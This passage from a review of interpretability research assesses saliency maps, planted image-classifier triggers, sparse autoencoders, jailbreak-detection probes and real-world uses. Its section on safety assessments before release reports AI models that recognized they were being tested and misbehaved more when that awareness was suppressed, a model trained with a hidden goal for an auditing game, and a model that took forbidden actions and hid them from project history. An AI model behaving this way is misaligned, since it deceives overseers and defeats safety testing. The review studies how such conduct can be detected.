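False alarms were as serious. In the dog task, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence of whether the network used it. Across the tasks, Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting tags that mattered but also the most prone to false alarms, which fits its poor results in the randomization tests.

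The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median recommendation on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
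| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the faulty network, but no group rejected it without a warning. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, clearly rejected it. A user who supplies the right concept already suspects the fault. The promise that people would use explanations to find faults (claim 9) therefore holds better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering something unexpected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

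### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier by altering a tiny share of its training data. Pasting a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. A fork already in the scene made the network label the photograph "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, for example to look like jaguar fur. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would probably not have raised suspicion.

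The team first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, in which each method received an image containing a pasted trigger and only had to highlight the trigger. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector.

Without such images, an auditor needs a method to construct the trigger from the network alone. Casper and colleagues tested nine, including four versions of feature visualization. They showed the resulting pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. No single method got people above 50% on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Two versions of feature visualization showed no convincing sign of working, while a third was among the best methods. Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong answer, perhaps because many neurons jointly recognize a trigger. The other leading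 methods came from research on fooling networks rather than explaining them.

People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, although the advantage was not statistically significant. No method revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be harder to find, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Auditors also don't get a list of eight candidates to choose from. But 12 triggers are a small sample, and a method that fails on them could still be useful for other faults.

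### How sparse autoencoders work

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders could undo superposition by separating the features that polysemantic neurons mix together. (Here "feature" again has its internal sense.) An autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$ from one layer of a model and turns it into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

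$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$. This penalty pushes most entries to zero. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways.

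The two-neuron example with a cat, a car and a flower shows why the penalty matters. A picture of a cat and a car produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three directions can rebuild these activations exactly as either 1 cat + 1 car + 0 flowers or 2 cats + 2 cars + 1 flower, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the first, which matches the picture.

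If a model's features are directions and only a few are active at a time, the sparsest description should tend to be the right one. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder might find ones they wouldn't have thought to look for. They label the features afterward, often by asking a language model what the texts that activate each feature have in common.

Early results with sparse autoencoders were encouraging. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), Bricken and colleagues in 2023, and a second group at about the same time, found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They also changed what the model wrote by holding a feature at a chosen value, which suggested that features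 could help people control a model as well as describe it.

### Autoencoders with random parts

These examples showed that some features were interpretable, but not that autoencoders had found the concepts the model uses. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead.

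The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features they were built from.

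Nobody knows the true features of real language models. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some parts stayed fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
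| Detecting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Researchers had used these scores as evidence that autoencoders learn meaningful features, but partly random autoencoders score nearly as well. The comparison is less stark than it sounds because the unfrozen parts still learned from the data, and in one version each feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A trained autoencoder may still have found real concepts, but these scores can't confirm it.

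### Contests with simple baselines

A more direct test is to use autoencoders for a task that people care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in March 2025. They wanted to detect prompts that ask a model for help with something harmful, even when the request is disguised with a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Their baseline was a linear probe on the model's raw activations.

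The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few clean concepts, such as danger or violence, should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples that might mislead an ordinary probe. They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

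The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on new prompts when given activations reconstructed by the autoencoder, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

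Autoencoders did help clean the training data. A feature for question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it may be an unusually vague one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to telling whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a practitioner who tries several kinds of classifier and picks the best one on validation data would do better on new cases if autoencoder classifiers were among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without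 them.

Autoencoders did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although the team had expected them to be more useful in difficult conditions. They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on a French test set because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

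Kantamneni and colleagues also found why an earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic might have favored autoencoders. Autoencoder classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets when both methods looked only at the last word of a prompt, and on 19.6% when the autoencoders could use their strongest response anywhere in the prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% against a fairer baseline that could also use the whole prompt. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

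Detection tests only half of what people wanted from autoencoders. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested steering, which means changing what a model writes. They took concepts from the existing labels of autoencoder features, and tried to make two Gemma models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and writing fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

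$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

This penalizes a low score on any criterion. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with a zero on any criterion gets zero. Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

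The competing methods had an advantage because they learned each concept from labeled examples, while the autoencoders did not. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought the existing feature labels were part of the problem. They relabeled features by matching them with tags people had put on online forum posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found a mislabeled feature, which identified Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labeled as responding to the names of researchers.

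Jørgensen and Hansen's result is a partial defense of autoencoders. They kept only the features that best matched a tag and seemed likely to affect the output, so the result doesn't cover concepts for which the autoencoder has no good feature. They also used labeled data, although one of the method's main attractions had been that it could work without labels. They reasonably object that prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions, but someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can still use a prompt instead of an autoencoder.

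### Did newer designs help?

Researchers have proposed many improved autoencoders, so the 2025 results might have reflected early versions. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from the previous two years and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

Small improvements are hard to detect because the tests are noisy. Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Scores on two of its measures sometimes fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Repeating one of these two tests on the same autoencoder with a new random seed changed the score by about 23% of its average. The most reliable measure of practical quality used the 113 datasets from the probing contest, and its scores varied by only about 0.2%.

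Even that measure did not reliably distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Some of the reported progress in autoencoder design may therefore have been due to chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can function well without learning reproducible features.

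### Discovering unknown concepts

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusion Google DeepMind drew from its contest. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers are more robust if they use only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder is. Smith and colleagues conceded a similar point, writing that they had become less sure that an ideal autoencoder should win.

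Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a linear probe starts with a concept people have defined, while an autoencoder is meant to find the model's own concepts. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good argument for using autoencoders to study a model, but it doesn't help a company that needs to block requests that are harmful by the company's own definition.

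In Anthropic's blind auditing game, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover what it was. The game combined a known answer with a realistic search, and it came closer than any classification contest to the promise that auditors could find dangerous behavior before a model's release (claim 16). Google DeepMind's researchers later counted extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

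Marks reported that semantic search, a simple baseline that finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, also worked well in the game. He took this to show that people can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realized. But an outside auditor may not have access to that data, so the autoencoder could still be useful when semantic search isn't possible.

A similar thing happened with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Marks and colleagues removed that reliance by having people pick out and delete the gender-related features. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but maintained that the method could help where no simple deletion is possible and nobody has data that separates the unwanted concept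 from the wanted one. Another commenter doubted that this would come up often, since people willing to put the same effort into collecting data could usually create such data.

Most people in this debate agreed that autoencoders are better at suggesting hypotheses than at detecting known concepts. Discovery is harder to score, though, because nobody can list everything there is to find. In the probing study, autoencoder features revealed that some sentences were mislabeled and that machine-written texts could be identified by a full stop at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find these flaws with an ordinary linear classifier, but they learned of them from the autoencoder first, which may be an advantage in practice.

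### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they would give basic research on autoencoders lower priority. They based this on several failures, including their own experiment and the contests in probing and steering. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and deciding to work on specific problems in AI safety with whatever methods worked.

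One reason was disappointment with earlier work. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately these reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team came to think this had taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow people to do. Reconstruction errors also showed no sign of disappearing. Ablation remained hard to interpret because of backup components like those in GPT-2 small. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behavior that now mattered, which was large models reasoning at length and acting on their own.

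The other reason was that models had begun to show behavior worth studying, such as deception and awareness of being tested. The team's main example came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, its rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They found the most effective direction by comparing just two prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

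This was a practical success achieved with very little understanding of the model. But changing activations can have side effects, so some of the 8% might have come from the intervention itself. The team acknowledged that ruling this out is a central difficulty in such work.

*A Pragmatic Vision* recommends that researchers choose a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on progress toward a larger goal. They should first try simple methods, such as prompting or linear probes, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. The team still does open-ended exploration, but limits it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test its findings. Predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behavior would count as a proxy task, so the approach doesn't exclude research aimed at understanding.

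The approach depends heavily on the choice of task. Marks had complained in the earlier debate that researchers often picked applications where interpretability was unlikely to help, so failure revealed little. Success can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

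The team claimed that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical problems, not that the more ambitious goal was impossible. Researchers have not settled the question. A year later, Barez and colleagues listed pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current research orientations, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs.

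## Use outside the laboratory

Records of how organizations used interpretability go back to the 1990s, but they mostly show that a method was used, not whether it improved anyone's work. A bank, for example, may attach explanations to its decisions because the law requires it to give reasons, whether or not the explanations are accurate or help anyone.

### Rule extraction in industry

Craven and Shavlik, two leading researchers in rule extraction, were disappointed by how little use their field had found. In *Rule Extraction* (1999), they wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had "not made as significant of an impact as it should have". They still expected it to matter, particularly in data mining, if researchers turned to several overlooked issues.

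Eleven years later, Diederich, Tickle and Geva reached a similar verdict in *Quo Vadis?* (2010). Diederich and Tickle had co-written the 1995 survey of the field, so they had little reason to understate its success. *Quo Vadis?* reported some significant applications, but also that data-mining tools generally did not include rule extraction and that a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. It attributed this to a lack of evaluation techniques and large benchmark data sets. The absence of rule extraction from standard tools probably limited adoption further, since analysts who wanted readable rules could more easily learn a decision tree directly from the data.

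Credit-risk evaluation was one of the more promising applications. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from networks trained on three sets of real credit data. They turned the rules into decision tables, in which a manager could look up why the network had classified an applicant as a good or bad risk. They concluded that the tables were "powerful management tools", but the study did not measure whether managers who had them made better lending decisions.

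Rules were also supposed to make it possible to use neural networks in safety-critical work (claim 6). In the early 2000s NASA funded research on this, using a flight-control system for a modified F-15 fighter. One of the system's networks kept learning during flight so that it could adjust if, say, part of the plane's steering failed. Ordinary testing isn't enough to certify such a network, because the network may change after the test.

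In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias devised a simple way to describe what the network had learned at a given moment. Each of its neurons handles the inputs that lie closest to it. For each neuron, the method records the lowest and highest values of each input and output variable across the training examples that neuron handled. Those ranges form a rule. A typical rule covers speeds from about Mach 0.74 to 0.77 and narrow ranges of altitude and two flight angles, and it gives a range for each of four numbers that describe how the plane will respond.

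Engineers could compare these ranges with the written requirements. If someone had started the network from unsuitable values, for instance, the rules might include speeds or altitudes at which the plane was never meant to fly. Engineers could also check whether the outputs changed smoothly from one rule to the next.

The rules were much less reliable than a safety case would need. In a first test, on a standard set of 150 flowers from three species, they agreed with the network only 82% of the time. The team was still working out how to measure accuracy on flight data, which came from a simulator. It also warned that a more exact description of the regions might be no easier to understand than the network's weights. The flight-control system had already completed successful test flights on the F-15, so the rules don't seem to have persuaded anyone to let the network fly. This counts against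 the idea that a lack of rules was the main obstacle.

### What DARPA's program achieved

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which aimed to help users understand and appropriately trust AI systems, ended in 2021. By then its researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the rest took part on their own, for example through an online marketplace. Turek summarized the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. He managed the program at the time, so he had an interest in its success.

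Some of the results support the program's goals:

- *Predicting the system (claim 10)*: A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar cases that it had learned from. The radiologists could predict the AI's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition.
- *Accuracy (claim 11)*: A team at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was looking at the right evidence, and to correct its answer if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.
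- *Finding and correcting faults (claims 9 and 12)*: People with an explanation tool were better at identifying classifiers with planted triggers than the automated systems available in September 2020. In a separate project on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice improved safety, and it raised their trust by significantly more than explanations alone did.

The accuracy result did not depend on a user understanding the explanation, because the computer used it directly. DARPA's leaders had expected to give up some accuracy for explainability, but came to think that explanations could sometimes improve performance, since training a system to produce them gives it more information to learn from. They acknowledged that this might not always be true.

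Turek also reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of reading an explanation could make people do worse. This fits Haag's later finding that adding explanations to AI predictions had a very small average benefit. Turek's claim that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong fits less well with Senoner and colleagues' later experiment, in which radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

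DARPA asked one team to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computer model and test it against the results, but the team produced only a descriptive account. DARPA also planned to test all the systems on common problems, but later let teams choose their own. The change allowed more kinds of work but made it harder to tell which approach was best. One contractor found that people formed badly mistaken ideas of how an AI worked and were reluctant to give them up.

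By the end of DARPA's program, its leaders thought that no single kind of explanation would suit every user and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether explanations worked. They published a collection of the program's software and papers. The successes that Turek described were experiments and prototypes, so they suggest that explanations might help the intelligence analysts and vehicle operators DARPA had in mind, but do not show that explanations helped them in practice.

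### Who used explanations in companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organizations. Some were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organizations had used them. Most of the organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company.

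Feature attribution was by far the most common approach, usually in the form of Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. None of the interviewees had deployed a method for explaining a whole model, such as rule extraction, although some had studied such methods. The main users were the engineers who built the models, who used explanations to look for errors before release. The people affected by the models' decisions rarely saw the explanations.

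Four cases show what the organizations gained and what stopped them from going further.

| Purpose of the model | Type of explanation | Use | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging credit risk | Shapley values | Risk analysts checked that the model relied on the factors a person would use | Applicants did not see the explanations |
| Reading drivers' facial expressions | Heatmaps | Engineers investigated false alarms in small sets of videos | Nobody could combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames in a meaningful way |
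| Pricing car insurance | Most influential training examples | The company hoped to show customers how it priced similar drivers | The method was too slow and kept picking the same unusual drivers |
| Checking Medicare applications | Small changes that would alter the result | The organization wanted to tell applicants how to correct errors | Some of the suggested changes were not feasible |

The company that read drivers' expressions found a real fault. It had trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, which often accompany a smile, but both networks focused on the mouth. The inventors of feature attribution had promised this kind of debugging (claim 9), and it worked partly because the engineers knew which part of the face the network should have used.

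The organizations generally treated experts' judgment as the standard for a good explanation. The company that worked on credit risk preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Judging explanations this way tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation should look absurd too, so a company that rejects surprising explanations may discard its best evidence that the model is flawed.

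Bhatt and colleagues also listed how organizations judged the explanations in eight uses. All eight relied on mathematical measures rather than on whether people made better decisions. For loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators, the measure was completeness, which means that the scores add up to the right total. Shapley values always do by design, so checking this doesn't show whether the loan officers benefited. One research scientist said that executives had promoted explanations strongly, but that providing them sometimes became a formality.

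AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a later experiment in a realistic setting, run with the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Professional fraud analysts reviewed past transactions, and the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent. Some analysts saw only the model's score, while others also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone.

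### When the law demands reasons

Lenders have a reason to use explanations even if these don't improve decisions. US law requires lenders to give the specific main reasons when they refuse someone credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, stated that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from this requirement. The CFPB also warned that methods like SHAP only approximate a model and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which it doubted they could always do.

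The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the many documents the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. The bureau withdrew its interpretation of the law, but the law itself still applies, so lenders must still give reasons.

SHAP is a convenient way to meet this requirement. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying and a particular applicant 40%. SHAP might divide the difference of −30 points into −20 for income, −15 for existing debts and +5 for a long credit history. The lender can then report low income and high debts as the main reasons. But the scores compare the applicant with an average, and don't show what would change the decision. The theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues implies that the −20 points alone can't even establish that a slightly higher income would help. An applicant who treats the notice as advice could therefore be misled,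 although the lender has followed the required form.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The case concerned a person whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by rerunning the model with different data, without any attribution method.

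The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of the financial firms surveyed already used AI, up from 58% two years earlier. Only about a third said they completely understood the AI they used, partly because much of it came from other companies. Wider use of AI increases demand for explanations without making them more accurate.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested explanations on consumers, the people that laws requiring explanations are meant to protect. In the experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), participants judged algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Some decisions contained errors, either in the applicant's data or in the algorithm's logic. The type of explanation affected how well people could spot the errors, but an explanation that helped with one kind of error did not necessarily help with the other.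 A rule that simply requires an explanation may therefore do little to help someone contest a decision.

### Medical images

Doctors were among the earliest intended users of saliency maps, since a heatmap can be laid over an X-ray to mark the suspicious area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared how well seven methods and radiologists located ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, which a doctor might most want help finding.

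Checking whether a map marks the diseased area tests its usefulness more than its faithfulness. A map can mark the wrong place because it is unfaithful, or because it faithfully shows that the network relied on something outside the diseased area. In either case, a doctor could not safely use the map to find the disease.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam pointed out that even when a heatmap highlights the right region of a lung, that region may contain both relevant and irrelevant details, and the map does not show which the network used. A doctor is likely to assume it used the feature a doctor would have used. They concluded that current methods could not justify trust in a single diagnosis, and recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing of the AI instead. They still saw a role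 for explanations in helping developers find faults in a model.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty AI. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps as explanations. A deliberately biased AI, which for example always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

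The heatmaps for the biased AI highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, a warning sign that most clinicians evidently missed or ignored. A hospital that bought the biased system because it came with explanations would have been worse off than one with no AI.

### Safety assessments before release

In 2025, AI developers began looking inside networks as part of their safety assessments. They publish these assessments in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The clearest example is Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes the experiment in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehavior.

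Ordinary tests had already shown that the model was suspicious, but not whether its suspicion affected its behavior. Anthropic's researchers used conversations designed to provoke misbehavior to look for sparse autoencoder features that had grown stronger during training. Many of the features that had grown most were related to fake or suspicious situations. The suppression experiment then provided evidence that the suspicion did affect the model's behavior. Without that evidence, readers of the system card might have trusted the good test scores.

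Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using interpretability to understand misconduct that researchers already knew about from the model's behavior. Early versions of the model had occasionally taken forbidden actions and then tried to hide them, for example by keeping a change to a file out of the project's history. The researchers examined the model's activations during these episodes and found active features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. This suggested that the model represented its actions as deceptive, even where its written reasoning left that unclear.

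Both cases partly fulfill the promise that auditors could find dangerous behavior before release (claim 16). They are harder to score than the blind auditing game because nobody knows what the auditors missed. The developer also chooses which findings to publish, and the labels on the features may be wrong.

Developers also use simpler methods in finished products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations to detect attempts at misuse. Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Because they reuse calculations the model has already made, they need far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. Early versions often failed on very long inputs, so the team had to redesign them. The probes are useful in practice, but they descend from the linear probes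 that served as a simple baseline for sparse autoencoders, and they can flag a dangerous request without explaining how the model processes it.

### Scientific discoveries

Scientists can often check a discovery without relying on the explanation that led to it, so the benefits of interpretability are easier to establish in science than in finance or medicine.

The clearest example comes from mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues studied knots, which mathematicians describe both by geometric measurements and by algebraic quantities. They trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric measurements. The network did much better than chance, which suggested an unknown connection between the two. The researchers then used gradients, as in the simplest saliency maps, to identify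 the three measurements that mattered most to the prediction. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem.

The proof holds whether or not the gradients were faithful to the network. The gradients only had to suggest a good idea, and the false first guess did no lasting harm because the mathematicians tested it before relying on it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also does not cover the gradient method, which in this case scored a handful of meaningful measurements instead of thousands of pixels.

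In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on bacteria and human cells, and trained networks on the results. The networks then rated about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, a search program looked for a part of the molecule that produced a high rating by itself. Compounds that share such a part form a class, so chemists could explore a family of possible drugs instead of isolated candidates. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a class that works against MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. One compound from this class also reduced infections in mice.

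The explanations were part of the search, and laboratory tests confirmed the result. It is uncertain how much the explanations added, because the networks' ratings alone would also have led to some active compounds. However, active compounds in the study were more common in the classes the explanations suggested. This is the closest any of these methods has come to a measured benefit in medicine, although a compound that works in mice may still fail in people.

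Researchers have also tried to teach people chess concepts taken from a superhuman program. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in its activations, that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept only those that seemed absent from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

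This study is the closest match to the idea of using a model as a microscope (claim 18), because people learned knowledge that came from inside the network. But it had only four players and no comparison group, so practice might explain some of the improvement. Players might have learned as much by studying strong moves chosen without any interpretability. The researchers also taught the concepts through examples and could not put most of them into words.

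In biology, most findings so far are rediscoveries. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In a single layer, they found features that matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules, while individual neurons matched at most 15. This is good evidence that the autoencoders separated concepts that neurons mix together, and the known concepts provided an independent check. Some features also responded to proteins that lacked the expected label in a standard database, which suggested that the database had omitted it. Filling such gaps adds modest but useful knowledge, and biologists can confirm each case by other means.

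## Which promises were kept and what preceded failure

The verdicts below require more evidence for firmer promises. A claim, goal or motivation counts as kept if it held in most direct tests on the kind of network it was meant for. A hope counts as kept after one well-documented success, because it was stated only as a possibility. "Partly kept" means the evidence supports part of the promise, or something other than the explanation may account for the success. "Not kept" means tests or records of use went against the promise, and "untested" means no known study measured the benefit directly.

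| No. | Promise, in short | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small trees agree with the network on nearly all new cases | Partly kept | Agreement was 85.7% to 95.9% on four tasks |
| 2 | Tree extraction works on large networks of any design | Kept | TREPAN needs only the network's answers, and it worked on networks of its time |
| 3 | Readers of rules gain well-founded confidence | Untested | Researchers measured the size of the trees, not the judgment of their readers |
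| 4 | Specialists learn something new from rules | Partly kept | Rules suggested that the twist of DNA mattered less than expected, but so did a program without a network |
| 5 | Rules are sometimes right more often than the network | Partly kept | Clear gains appeared only on artificial problems |
| 6 | Rules lead to safety-critical use of networks | Not kept | The F-15 network flew before engineers had reliable rules |
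| 7 | Attribution scores are faithful | Partly kept | Grad-CAM maps changed with the upper layers, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did |
| 8 | Explanations help people choose models and judge outputs | Partly kept | People marked down networks that relied on visible backgrounds, but judged single outputs little better |
| 9 | People find and repair faults with explanations | Partly kept | Engineers found a faulty smile detector, but testers without a warning did not clearly reject faulty networks |
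| 10 | Users predict a system's success and perform better | Partly kept | Radiologists predicted an AI's diagnoses, but the average gain in performance was tiny |
| 11 | Models that are easier to explain stay accurate | Kept | Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.7 points on three image tasks, by DARPA's account |
| 12 | Users correct a system's errors | Partly kept | Users' advice made a self-driving system safer, but it is unclear how much explanations contributed |
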